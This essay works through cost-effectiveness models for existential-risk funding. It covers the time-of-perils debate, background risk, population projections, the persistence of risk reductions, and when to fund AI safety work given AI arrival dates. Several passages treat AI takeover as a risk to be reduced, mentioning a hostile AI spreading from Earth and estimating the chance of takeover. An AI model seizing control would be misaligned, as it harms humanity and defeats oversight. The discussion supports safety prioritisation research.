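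Bostrom's multiplication is correct if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But a programme today mostly affects the risk in this century. If the risk is 20% in every century, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves only about 50 lives in expectation. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. Bostrom's figure would be right if all risk ended with this century, so his calculation implicitly assumes an extreme version of the time of perils.

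The next mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything a programme does not address. Millett and Snyder-Beattie credited their biosecurity programme with protecting 10^16 future life-years, which assumes that nothing else would end humanity first. Thorstad recalculated their costs with a total extinction risk of 20% per century. He also questioned whether spending $250 billion would lower biological risk by 1% in all future centuries, and calculated the cost if the reduction lasted only one century. The table uses the highest estimate of biological risk from each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods, which gives the lowest cost.

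| Basis for the risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk, permanent reduction | With 20% total risk, reduction for one century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| Dangerous laboratory research | $31 | $12,500 | $62,500 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 | $7,100 | $36,000 |

In the last column, even the most favourable estimate is worse value than malaria nets. But the comparison depends heavily on the 20% risk. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the $250 in the first row becomes $1.25.

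The third mistake is to assume that Earth will always hold about 10 billion people, as estimates of the future often do. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually have 1.66 children each on average. On that path, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 100 trillion if the population stayed at 10 billion for a million years.

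The foundation's choice would still depend on how much it costs to reduce extinction risk. If 30 billion people are still to come and 8 billion are alive now, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves up to 3.8 million lives in expectation. At $1 billion per basis point, saving a life costs about $260, far less than the $5,000 that a good global health charity needs. At $100 billion per basis point, it costs about $26,000, and the charity is the better choice.

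Extrapolating birth rates over many centuries is also very uncertain. They could rise if groups with large families became a growing share of the population, or if technology made it easier to raise children. Thorstad doubts both possibilities, because birth rates are falling even in the groups with the largest families, and they fell in rich countries while washing machines and shorter working hours were making parenthood easier.

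He also tests a much more optimistic future from a model by Christian Tarsney, in which people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compared spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on 10,000 healthy years of life today. Preventing extinction was the better use of the money if the long-run risk was below about 1.3% a century. But settlers may stay on a new planet until it is crowded. If they take a thousand years to fill each one and then travel five light-years to the next, humanity spreads 20 times more slowly, and the threshold falls to about 0.15% a century.

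### Reasons to expect a safer future

Whether these corrections matter depends mostly on how much the risk will fall, if at all. Sagan, and later Ord, gave one argument that it could fall: humanity has gained power faster than wisdom, but could bring its new technologies under control as it learns patience, prudence and cooperation.

*High risk, low reward* objects that neither of them explains how this would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands within a few centuries. Suppose a country with 5% of the world's people began to act on behalf of everyone. It would count 20 times as many lives when deciding how much to spend on safety, but even this large change may be far too small to reduce the risk that much. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much a twentyfold increase in concern would improve safety. Still, those who expect a drop from 20% to 0.1% should explain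 what would cause it.

Space settlement might also reduce later risk, because a disaster on one planet would leave people alive on the others. If each of three settlements had an independent 20% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. Thorstad accepts that settlement would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000. Travelers could carry an engineered pathogen between planets, and a hostile AI that had taken over Earth would probably spread to other planets too. Settlements light-years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years.

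In a comment on the Rethink Priorities version of a later model, one reader replied that enough settlements would make extinction extremely unlikely, as long as the dangers they faced were at least partly independent. That independence matters more than the number of settlements, because adding settlements doesn't reduce the chance of a catastrophe that reaches all of them. If that chance is 1% each century, the total risk per century can never fall below 1%.

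Safe AI could lower later risk more directly. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists, but humanity may face the danger of creating the first AI systems more capable than people only once. If AI's 10% disappeared from Ord's estimate after this century and all the other risks stayed the same, the remaining risk would be about 7.4% a century. Reducing risk by a basis point would then be worth 0.0014*v*, compared with 0.0006*v* if the total stayed at one in six. The effect would be much larger only if AI also controlled the other risks, for example by detecting new pathogens or enforcing peace.

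Bostrom has suggested that a single AI-assisted authority could do this. *High risk, low reward* sets the possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves a large gap in Thorstad's case, since AI is the largest risk in Ord's list and also the most plausible cause of a sudden, lasting fall. Such an authority could itself become a permanent dystopia, which a model of extinction would count as a success. (Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued separately that economic growth will lead societies to buy more safety.)

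### How much a small chance of safety is worth

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks Thorstad's doubts, even if justified, do not support Thorstad's conclusion. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes Yetter-Chappell's argument that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. On this argument, someone who wants to show that the stakes are low has to show that the time of perils is vanishingly unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

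The strength of this reply depends on how low the risk eventually goes. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. The average value of reducing risk by one basis point is then about 0.0015*v*, three times its value under constant risk. An increase of that size could change some decisions, but it is far from astronomical.

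Carl Shulman has guessed that long-run risk could be one in a million per century, according to a comment on the Rethink Priorities post. If risk falls to that level after the time of perils, reducing risk now by a basis point is worth 100*v*. A 1% chance of such a future contributes 1*v* to the expected value, making it 2,000 times the value under constant risk. A 5 in a million chance would be enough to double the constant-risk value.

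Thorstad answers that even 1% needs an argument. The versions of the hypothesis that produce the largest values combine several strong claims: the risk is now 10% to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very improbable, because they contradict one another. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. The stakes would be enormous, but such a future is too improbable to justify changing anyone's plans.

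He also warns against using the same reply repeatedly. If the foundation assigns a 1% chance to future risk being very low, and a 1% chance to the population being very large if so, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. Further doubts, such as whether to act on tiny probabilities at all, soon eliminate even a very large advantage.

In a comment below the post, Chappell replied that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols and that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He is right about expected value, and the remaining disagreement is about probabilities. Another commenter suggested that 1 in 10,000 would be too low for the time of perils hypothesis.

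There are reasons to go higher than that. Humanity's long history of low natural risk is a precedent for a long period of safety. Also, a constant risk of 20% per century gives humanity about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting 100 centuries, which is a very confident prediction about people whose technology and institutions we cannot foresee.

Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. One reader of the Rethink Priorities post imagined that the risk per century never changes but could be anything from 0% to 100%, with all values equally likely. The estimated risk in the first century is 50%. If humanity survives, the lower values become more likely, so the estimate falls to a third in the second century and a quarter in the third. The chance of lasting 100 centuries is 1 in 101, compared with less than 1 in 10^30 if the risk were known to be 50%. Most of the expected future in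 this example comes from the possibility that the constant risk is fairly low.

### Changing risks and effects that fade

A fixed risk per century is too crude for a foundation that expects most of the danger in the next 20 years, or whose programme may last for only five. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, therefore works in years and allows both the risk and the value to change over time. If *r*ₜ is the risk in year *t* and *v*ₜ is the value of that year, the expected value of the future is the sum over all years of

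*v*ₜ × (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₜ).

The expected value of the future is the sum, over every year *t*, of that year's value multiplied by the chance of surviving to the end of it. A programme's value is how much it raises this sum. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and then 0.01% a year until the world ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

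Muñoz Morán uses the term "persistence" for how long a reduction in risk lasts. A law might last only five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. The table shows the value of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its current level for different lengths of time, expressed in days of the present world. Each year has the same value in these scenarios.

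| How the risk changes | Cut lasts 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.18 | 1.7 | 11 | 16 |
| Falls after one dangerous period | 3.2 | 32 | 76 | 114 |
| Falls, then rises for a second dangerous period | 2.7 | 26 | 62 | 139 |
| Declines gradually | 0.19 | 1.8 | 12 | 18 |

Making a reduction in risk last ten times as long makes it nearly ten times as valuable if it was short-lived, but adds proportionally much less if it was already long-lasting, because humanity is less likely to be around to benefit. When there is only one dangerous period, a reduction that lasts 500 years is worth little more than twice as much as one that lasts 50, because most of the danger passes before the 500 years are over. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value of a short-lived reduction by about a fifth, because surviving the first period no longer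 brings lasting safety. It raises the value of a 2,000-year reduction, which protects people in both periods.

Assumptions about growth affect the result far more than any of this. With one dangerous period and a five-year cut in risk, the result is about three days if every year is equally valuable. It is about 55,000 years if value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space. Muñoz Morán concludes that nobody should have much confidence in a single estimate.

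A reader of the Rethink Priorities version noticed that the 0.01% cut is a relative reduction, although the report describes it as one basis point. At a risk of 0.22% a year, the cut lowers annual risk by only about 0.002 basis points while it lasts. Another reader objected to the risk of 0.01% a year that remains after the dangerous periods. Even that risk leaves humanity a chance of only about 1 in 10^43 of surviving another million years, so the model excludes the very long futures that matter most to Chappell's argument.

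Muñoz Morán suspects that few programmes lower the risk for more than 50 years. Politics and technology change, and somebody else may eventually take the same precaution.

### Choosing between a large cut now and a small lasting one

The ranking of two programmes can reverse when we count how long their effects last. Suppose existential risk this century is 20%. Programme A lowers this century's risk by 100 basis points and then ends. Programme B creates an institution that lowers the risk by 50 basis points in every century.

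| What happens after this century | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 20% without B | 0.05*v* | 0.13*v* |
| Risk falls to 0.1%, and B can't lower it further | 10*v* | 5*v* |
| Risk falls to 0.1% without B and 0.09% with B | 10*v* | 94*v* |

If the danger continues, B is better because its effect accumulates. If the danger is about to end and B addresses only the risks that are ending, A is better because it reduces risk twice as much before then, and B's later effects have no value. But if B also removes a tenth of the risk that remains afterwards, it makes a very long future about 11% longer on average, which is worth far more than A's effect.

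A funder who believes in the time of perils therefore has reason to favour large, immediate reductions in risk. A programme that could permanently lower the remaining risk, even slightly, would be more valuable still. The funder would need good evidence before paying for one, because an institution set up today is unlikely to keep its purpose for thousands of years.

The reversal also appears in Muñoz Morán's figures, where every cut is temporary. If the risk is constant, a 0.5% relative cut that lasts five years is worth 9 days, and a 0.01% cut that lasts 2,000 years is worth 16. If the risk falls after one dangerous period, the five-year cut is worth about 160 days and the 2,000-year cut is worth 114.

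### Survival or a better future

All these calculations treat the value of a surviving world as something the foundation can't change. The philosopher William MacAskill challenged this approach in the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, arguing that improving the future that humanity will have if it survives may matter more than making survival more likely.

The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, but survivors can expect a future only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible value. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first.

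The example depends on the assumption that survivors would create a future only 10% as good as possible. Someone who thinks they would probably create one 90% as good as possible would see more to gain from ensuring survival than from improving the future. Even where the possible gain is large, the next dollar might do little to achieve it. Improving the whole future by a relative 1%, from 10% to 10.1% of the best possible, is worth the same as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%, or by 80 basis points. If the foundation can reduce risk for $1 billion per basis point, it should prefer to improve the future only if a lasting 1% improvement costs less than $80 billion.

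Later risks reduce both benefits equally, so they don't affect that exchange rate unless the improvement fades. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% after this century. A permanent improvement of 1% is worth 8*v*, but one that lasts only until the end of the century is worth 0.008*v*. Later generations can undo better laws or values, whereas humanity doesn't have to keep protecting itself from a danger it has already escaped. MacAskill's case is therefore strongest if decisions made soon, such as who controls advanced AI or how people divide up space, will shape the future for a very long time.

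Another advantage of focusing on survival is that people with very different values can support it, even though they may disagree about what would make the future better. A donor who tries to set the world's values permanently could choose the wrong ones. If humanity survives, later generations can correct mistakes, unless a dictatorship or something similar prevents them. Work to prevent such an outcome both improves the future and reduces existential risk, because a permanent dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe.

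Muñoz Morán thinks efforts to improve the future could compete with reducing extinction risk, but leaves both these efforts and futures with negative value to later work. If the future were likely to contain more suffering than happiness, reducing extinction risk could do harm, but improving the future would still do good.

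## Choosing which work to do early and which to leave for later

Whether the foundation wants to prevent extinction or improve the future that follows, it has to decide which kinds of work to pay for first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord assumed that the effort would take decades and asked which parts of it people should do early.

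### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's main reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that early work loses value because distant problems are harder to see and aim at. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn later that AI was not the largest risk, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

These doubts compound. A hypothetical research project might have a 30% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of taking a useful approach, and a 50% chance of being something nobody else would have done. If people will know in twenty years which projects meet all three conditions, this one is worth 7.5% as much now as a project chosen with that knowledge would be then. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

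Other kinds of work, such as changing course, are worth more when done early. If a field will spend $10 million a year for 20 years, a review that makes its spending 10% more effective is worth $20 million at the start and $10 million halfway through. (The later review would be better informed, so a funder may want both.) Self-improvement is similar, because people and organisations benefit for longer from skills they gain early. Ord also includes political influence here, and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

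Growth can have a larger effect. Ord suggested that an hour of movement building, which means persuading other people to give time or money to the cause, could produce a hundred hours of work later if the movement grew about 17% a year for 30 years. After only ten years at that rate, the hour would become fewer than five, so the result depends heavily on how long the growth lasts. Growth will slow once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast could lose its original values or fall apart.

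Ord's last reason to start early is what he calls serial depth. Some work consists of steps that must follow one another, as each storey of a skyscraper has to wait for the one below. If a solution needs five stages of research and each takes two years however many people work on it, researchers must start ten years before the deadline. Ord was least sure of this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

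He concluded that people should focus on capacity building and changing course for about a decade, then move towards direct work. Money, influence and skilled people remain useful whichever risk turns out to matter most. He guessed that using labour this way could produce ten times as much value. If that guess and the one about early research use the same baseline, an hour of capacity building in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of direct research.

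The advice depended on having plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He also thought there might be more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st.

Even assuming those dates, Ord's 2014 article supported doing some direct work early. Research can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the subject and give fundraisers something concrete to describe. In each case, the benefit comes mainly from directing the overall effort better or helping it grow faster, rather than from the research result itself.

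### Two models of early and late AI

Capacity building achieves little if the danger arrives before the capacity is ready. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt examined this problem by comparing safety work for two scenarios. In the early one, people develop roughly human-level AI within 20 years, by 2035. In the late one, they develop it in the 50 years after that. He left out scenarios in which it comes later or never, because present work would probably matter less in them.

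His model of direct work multiplies three ratios, with S for the early scenario ("soon") and L for the late one:

value of work on S / value of work on L = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

Here *p* is the chance of the scenario, and *n* is the relevance of work done now, allowing for nearsightedness. The total relevant work that people will do before they need a solution is *r*. The last ratio has the late scenario on top because, with logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work does less good when the total is larger.

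Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked. He also asked them how much work had already been done, for use in another model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the early scenario relative to the late one | Eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early relative to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
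| Total work before the deadline, late relative to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late relative to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The median of 0.22 means the early scenario has about an 18% chance if one of the two must happen. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so an extra unit of direct work is worth about three times as much when aimed at the early scenario. The early scenario is less likely, but researchers can see it more clearly, and far fewer people will have time to work on it.

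This model assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, by contrast, work on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline, and raising today's total by 1% keeps every later total 1% higher. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total is, so the value of one more unit depends on the share it adds to the work done so far, and the deadline no longer matters. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

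If the other median estimates stay the same, the direct-work model favours the early scenario when its probability is above about 6%, while the growth model favours it only above 25%. The median researcher's estimate of 18% lies between these thresholds, so the models give different answers.

The other inputs are just as uncertain. One researcher thought the late scenario would receive only 1.4 times as much work as the early one, which would lower the first result from 3.3 to 0.46 and favour the late scenario. If ten times as much work has already gone into the late scenario, the growth model's result rises from 0.66 to 2.2 and favours the early one. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer.

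A different returns curve could also change the result. If the marginal effect falls with the square root of total work, the factor of 10 becomes about 3.2, and the direct-work model gives 1.04, almost exactly a tie. Cotton-Barratt noted that the assumption of logarithmic returns was doing "quite a bit of work".

He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models and saw weak support for more work on early scenarios. He also suspected that people avoid such work because it is likely to look foolish afterwards. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, people who prepare for that have a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted their time, even if preparing was a good decision.

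### How much difference work makes at each date

By 2026, many forecasters thought powerful AI could arrive well before 2035. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They asked how much leverage people have in each case, meaning the expected impact of their work if that scenario comes true, leaving aside how likely it is.

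For work to prevent AI from taking over, they define impact as

reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

The usual argument for concentrating on the earliest dates is that fewer people are preparing for AI to arrive early and the risk of takeover is probably higher if it does. MacAskill and Taylor add that the value of the future may also depend on when AI arrives. Assuming AI does not take over, each of them estimated the probabilities of four conditions, each given that the previous ones are met. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance of a future close to the best possible.

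| Condition | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
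| All four | 21%, 27%, 16% | 4.4%, 6.8%, 4.2% |

Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that the future is worth most with an arrival in 2035. Taylor puts its value about 30% above that for 2027, and MacAskill puts it more than 50% above. Their estimates for 2035 are between 60% and 75% above those for 2045. (The note gives Taylor's 2045 total as 0.14, which would make the difference 93%, but her four figures multiply to 0.16.) Their totals for 2027 differ by a factor of nearly five, but most of that difference cancels out when each person compares one date with another.

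Each end of the range has its own danger. If AI arrives in 2027, progress may be so sudden that one company or government gains overwhelming power. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of such dominance in that case, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does become dominant. Together, these add about 19 percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration of power. She thinks China has an even chance of being dominant by 2045, and that its dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. But a later arrival also gives institutions more warning and researchers more time.

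By these figures, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could lower it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can probably do this. Funders may not be able to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully when there is no time to train people or build organisations. MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to concentrate on scenarios nearer to 2035.

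A grant's expected value also depends on how likely each scenario is. Using Taylor's figures, suppose a grant would remove 2 basis points of takeover risk if AI arrives in 2027 and 1 if it arrives in 2035. Its value is proportional to 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 in the early scenario and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 in the later one. But if 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the later scenario contributes more to the grant's expected value.

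Work to improve the future after a successful transition, for example by preventing coups, has value only if AI does not take over, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely if the transition comes later. They could not tell whether such work would become easier or harder, since later workers will understand the problem better but may have less influence over whoever builds the AI. They tentatively recommend aiming this work at transitions around 2045.

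They did not trust their numbers much. Before making the estimates, they had expected the future to be worth most with the latest arrival, and they say that on another day their estimates could have been highest for the earliest.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to choose between an early and a late arrival of transformative AI, so planners should take a wide range of dates seriously. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with human ones and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. In an interview with Robert Wiblin the same year, he said he could not rule it out within nine months.

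Forecasters known for expecting advanced AI soon also give wide ranges of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Ord points out that a plan built around any one of those dates would ignore most of what Kokotajlo believes about the timing.

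Officials should not treat uncertainty as permission to choose whichever date they find convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as though it won't because experts find that credible too. Governments also cannot wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, since it will probably last until the events happen.

Ord therefore wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake by neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or building an organisation.

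He gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It therefore needs to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that takes effect immediately to be equally worthwhile.

The book has to be even better if work achieves more in the worlds where AI comes soon. Suppose a quick project does three times as much good in those worlds as in the others. Its expected value is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, while the book's is still 0.8. To match it, the book has to do 1.75 times as much good as the quick project does in the worlds where AI comes later. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. He guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains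 the best about half the time after they account for these considerations.

### Giving extra weight to the next few years

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts more weight on early arrival dates for AI. *Timelines to what?*, which tlevin published in Coefficient Giving's newsletter in June 2026, gives two of his reasons. Each person's contribution matters less if AI arrives late, because world leaders and many others will have had time to address the problem. People can also aim their work more precisely if AI arrives soon, because they already know which companies, countries and techniques are likely to be involved.

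The post uses these arguments to weight different periods. It starts with the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period, since some will come well before or after any technical milestone. In a conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt estimated these shares at 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. The post multiplies them by 3, 1 and ⅓ to allow for leverage, which gives 45, 45 and 13.3, or about 44%, 44% and 13% of the total.

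The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and tlevin says they could be completely wrong. The table shows how the estimates would change with other multipliers.

| Multipliers | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (no adjustment) | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| 1.5, 1, ⅔ | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| 3, 1, ⅓ (the post) | 44% | 44% | 13% |
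| ⅓, 1, 3 | 3% | 26% | 71% |

The last row could be more accurate for work on improving the future after a successful transition, if MacAskill and Taylor are right that such work has more leverage on later dates.

The calculation also applies multipliers meant for worlds in which AI arrives early or late to estimates of when people will make important decisions. People will make some important decisions before 2029 even if AI does not arrive until 2040, and the post triples the weight of those too. If Greenblatt already gave early decisions extra importance because he thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, the multiplier may partly count that danger twice.

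The post's example is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective until 2036 and have no effect after that. Suppose they achieve nothing while studying and that all the decisions before 2029 fall in those two years. Without an adjustment for leverage, going straight to work is worth 15 + 45 = 60, and taking the degree is worth 45 × 1.4 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With the early multiplier of 3, going straight to work is worth 45 + 45 = 90, while the degree is still worth 63.

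The two options are equal when the early multiplier is 1.2, so the degree is the worse choice even if the true multiplier is much lower than 3, provided the other assumptions hold. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worthwhile. tlevin does not conclude that nobody should study, and notes that a degree is at least flexible. Research designed for a late arrival can suffer more, because researchers have to guess what the world will look like by then.

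### Matching the work to the date

A planner has to ask when a project will pay off and which arrival dates it would help with. The table combines suggestions by MacAskill and Taylor with Delaney's from *What timelines to act on*.

| Arrival of powerful AI | Work that suits it |
|---|---|
| Within a few years | Policy inside AI companies; detailed plans that use existing safety techniques |
| At almost any date | US government policy |
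| In ten years or more | Policy in China and middle powers; outreach to students; support for politicians at the start of their careers; growth of the field |

Work that prepares for AI arriving early often remains useful if it arrives late, because the researchers it trains can move on to other problems, whereas outreach to school pupils does very little if AI arrives in two years. This favours preparing for early dates. But MacAskill and Taylor point out that people cannot postpone all the long-term work until they know they have time. If a safety research community in China takes ten years to build, someone has to start in 2026 to have one in 2036.

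The foundation should also consider what other funders support. If returns are logarithmic, a field should divide its total spending among periods in proportion to their weights. Suppose the whole field will spend $10 billion, including the foundation's $1 billion, and the foundation accepts tlevin's weight of 44% for the period before 2029. The field should then spend $4.4 billion on that period. If other funders are already spending $5 billion on it, the foundation should put all its money into later periods, even though it considers the early one very important. Ord suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be betting too heavily on an early arrival, while tlevin is not sure that the field's present allocation differs much from the one his weights imply.

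Some plans hardly depend on when advanced AI arrives. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that most new forecasts make no difference to a strong intervention such as her campaign to pause development of the most advanced models. She is right that a forecast has no practical value if every plausible answer leads to the same choice. But even a campaign for a pause has to decide whether to spend its money on lobbying this year or on recruiting members who will be effective in five years.

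### Which questions to leave for later AI assistance

Ord gave better tools as one reason to leave direct research until later, and AI that can do research itself would be an unusually powerful tool. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do at least 100 times as much work on a question as people can do today, and will finish before anyone needs the answer. Today's work would add almost nothing if that happened and would keep its full value otherwise, so its expected value is about half of what it would be with no chance of AI help. With a 90% chance of help, it is about a tenth.

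With logarithmic returns, the best budget for each of several equally important questions is proportional to the chance that AI will not overtake present work on it. If the chances that AI will overtake the work are 0%, 50% and 90% for three such questions, a foundation with $16 million should spend about $10 million, $5 million and $1 million on them respectively. The prospect of AI assistance is therefore a reason to spend less on a question, but seldom a reason to ignore it.

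A chance as high as 90% is hard to justify for most questions. AI could become excellent at engineering while still poor at philosophy or strategy. Companies might keep their best systems to themselves, or a decision might come sooner than expected. The worlds in which help doesn't arrive may also be more dangerous than average, which would make an answer more valuable there. A researcher working on such a question now should design the work for those worlds, where no capable AI adviser will be available to carry it out.

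The best questions to postpone are those that nobody has to answer until AI is far more capable. People do not yet need to know how to divide up distant galaxies or what laws should govern dealings between humans and superintelligent systems. They may need to know much sooner which checks on political power would stop working if AI did most of a government's work, because officials would have to repair those checks beforehand. They may also need to know early whether AI will help people make biological weapons before it helps anyone defend against them.

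Faster research also cannot remove every delay. An AI system might design a better pathogen monitoring network in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the laboratories, train the staff and persuade governments to share their data. A foundation that expects to need such a network should begin the slow parts early, even if it leaves some technical questions for later.

Some human research makes later AI research more useful. People who have worked on a question for a few months are better able to define it, collect the evidence an AI system would need, and recognise a poor answer that sounds convincing. They may also discover that the question is more urgent than it seemed.

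AI assistance also gives a funder a reason to save some money for later. MacAskill and Taylor note that once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without finding and training each worker. They think this opportunity is more likely to last long enough to be useful if AI arrives later and then progresses more slowly. If AI arrives soon and improves very quickly, the funder may have little time to spend its savings.

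## Spending now or investing to spend later

Saving is worthwhile only if the money does more good later than it would have done at once. A donor can test this by multiplying three quantities. Waiting wins if

*G* × *E* × *S* > 1.

*G* is the factor by which the investment grows after inflation. *E* is how much good a dollar does later relative to a dollar today. *S* is the chance that the money is still usable by then and that whoever controls it spends it as the donor intended.

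If the foundation invests for ten years at 5%, *G* is 1.63. With a 90% chance that the money remains usable and serves its purpose, waiting breaks even when *E* is 0.68, so the foundation should save if it expects a dollar spent later to do at least about two-thirds as much good as one spent today.

The test applies to the next dollar, not the whole budget. The more a donor spends this year, the less good another dollar does this year, which makes saving look better. A large donor will usually spend some money now and invest the rest.

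The three quantities also depend on one another, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, the fund grows twentyfold but has only a 5% chance of being spent in time. If it advances slowly, the fund doubles and the chance is 95%. The correct method is to multiply growth by chance within each scenario, which gives 1 and 1.9, and then average the results, which gives 1.45. Multiplying the average growth, elevenfold, by the average chance, 50%, gives 5.5. That is too high mostly because it combines the fund's growth in the fast scenario with its chance of being spent in time in the slow one.

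### The case for patience

US shares returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill (2019) writes that money grows about 7.5-fold in thirty years at that rate, but he expects future returns to be lower. At 5%, it grows 4.3-fold over the same period.

Studies of cash transfers to poor households have found returns of 30% to 39% a year, which seems to favour giving now. MacAskill replies that a donor can reinvest the profits from shares, whereas the recipients of cash will mostly spend their returns on other things. The benefits spread through the economy and eventually grow only as fast as it does, at about 2.25% a year. A later gift would bring similar indirect benefits, so they count in favour of giving at any time.

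Fundraising is an exception, because some of the money it brings in can pay for more fundraising. Giving What We Can is a group MacAskill co-founded that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. Its lowest estimate was that each dollar it spent raised $6 for recommended charities. Resources put into this kind of capacity building can grow faster than shares, at least for a while.

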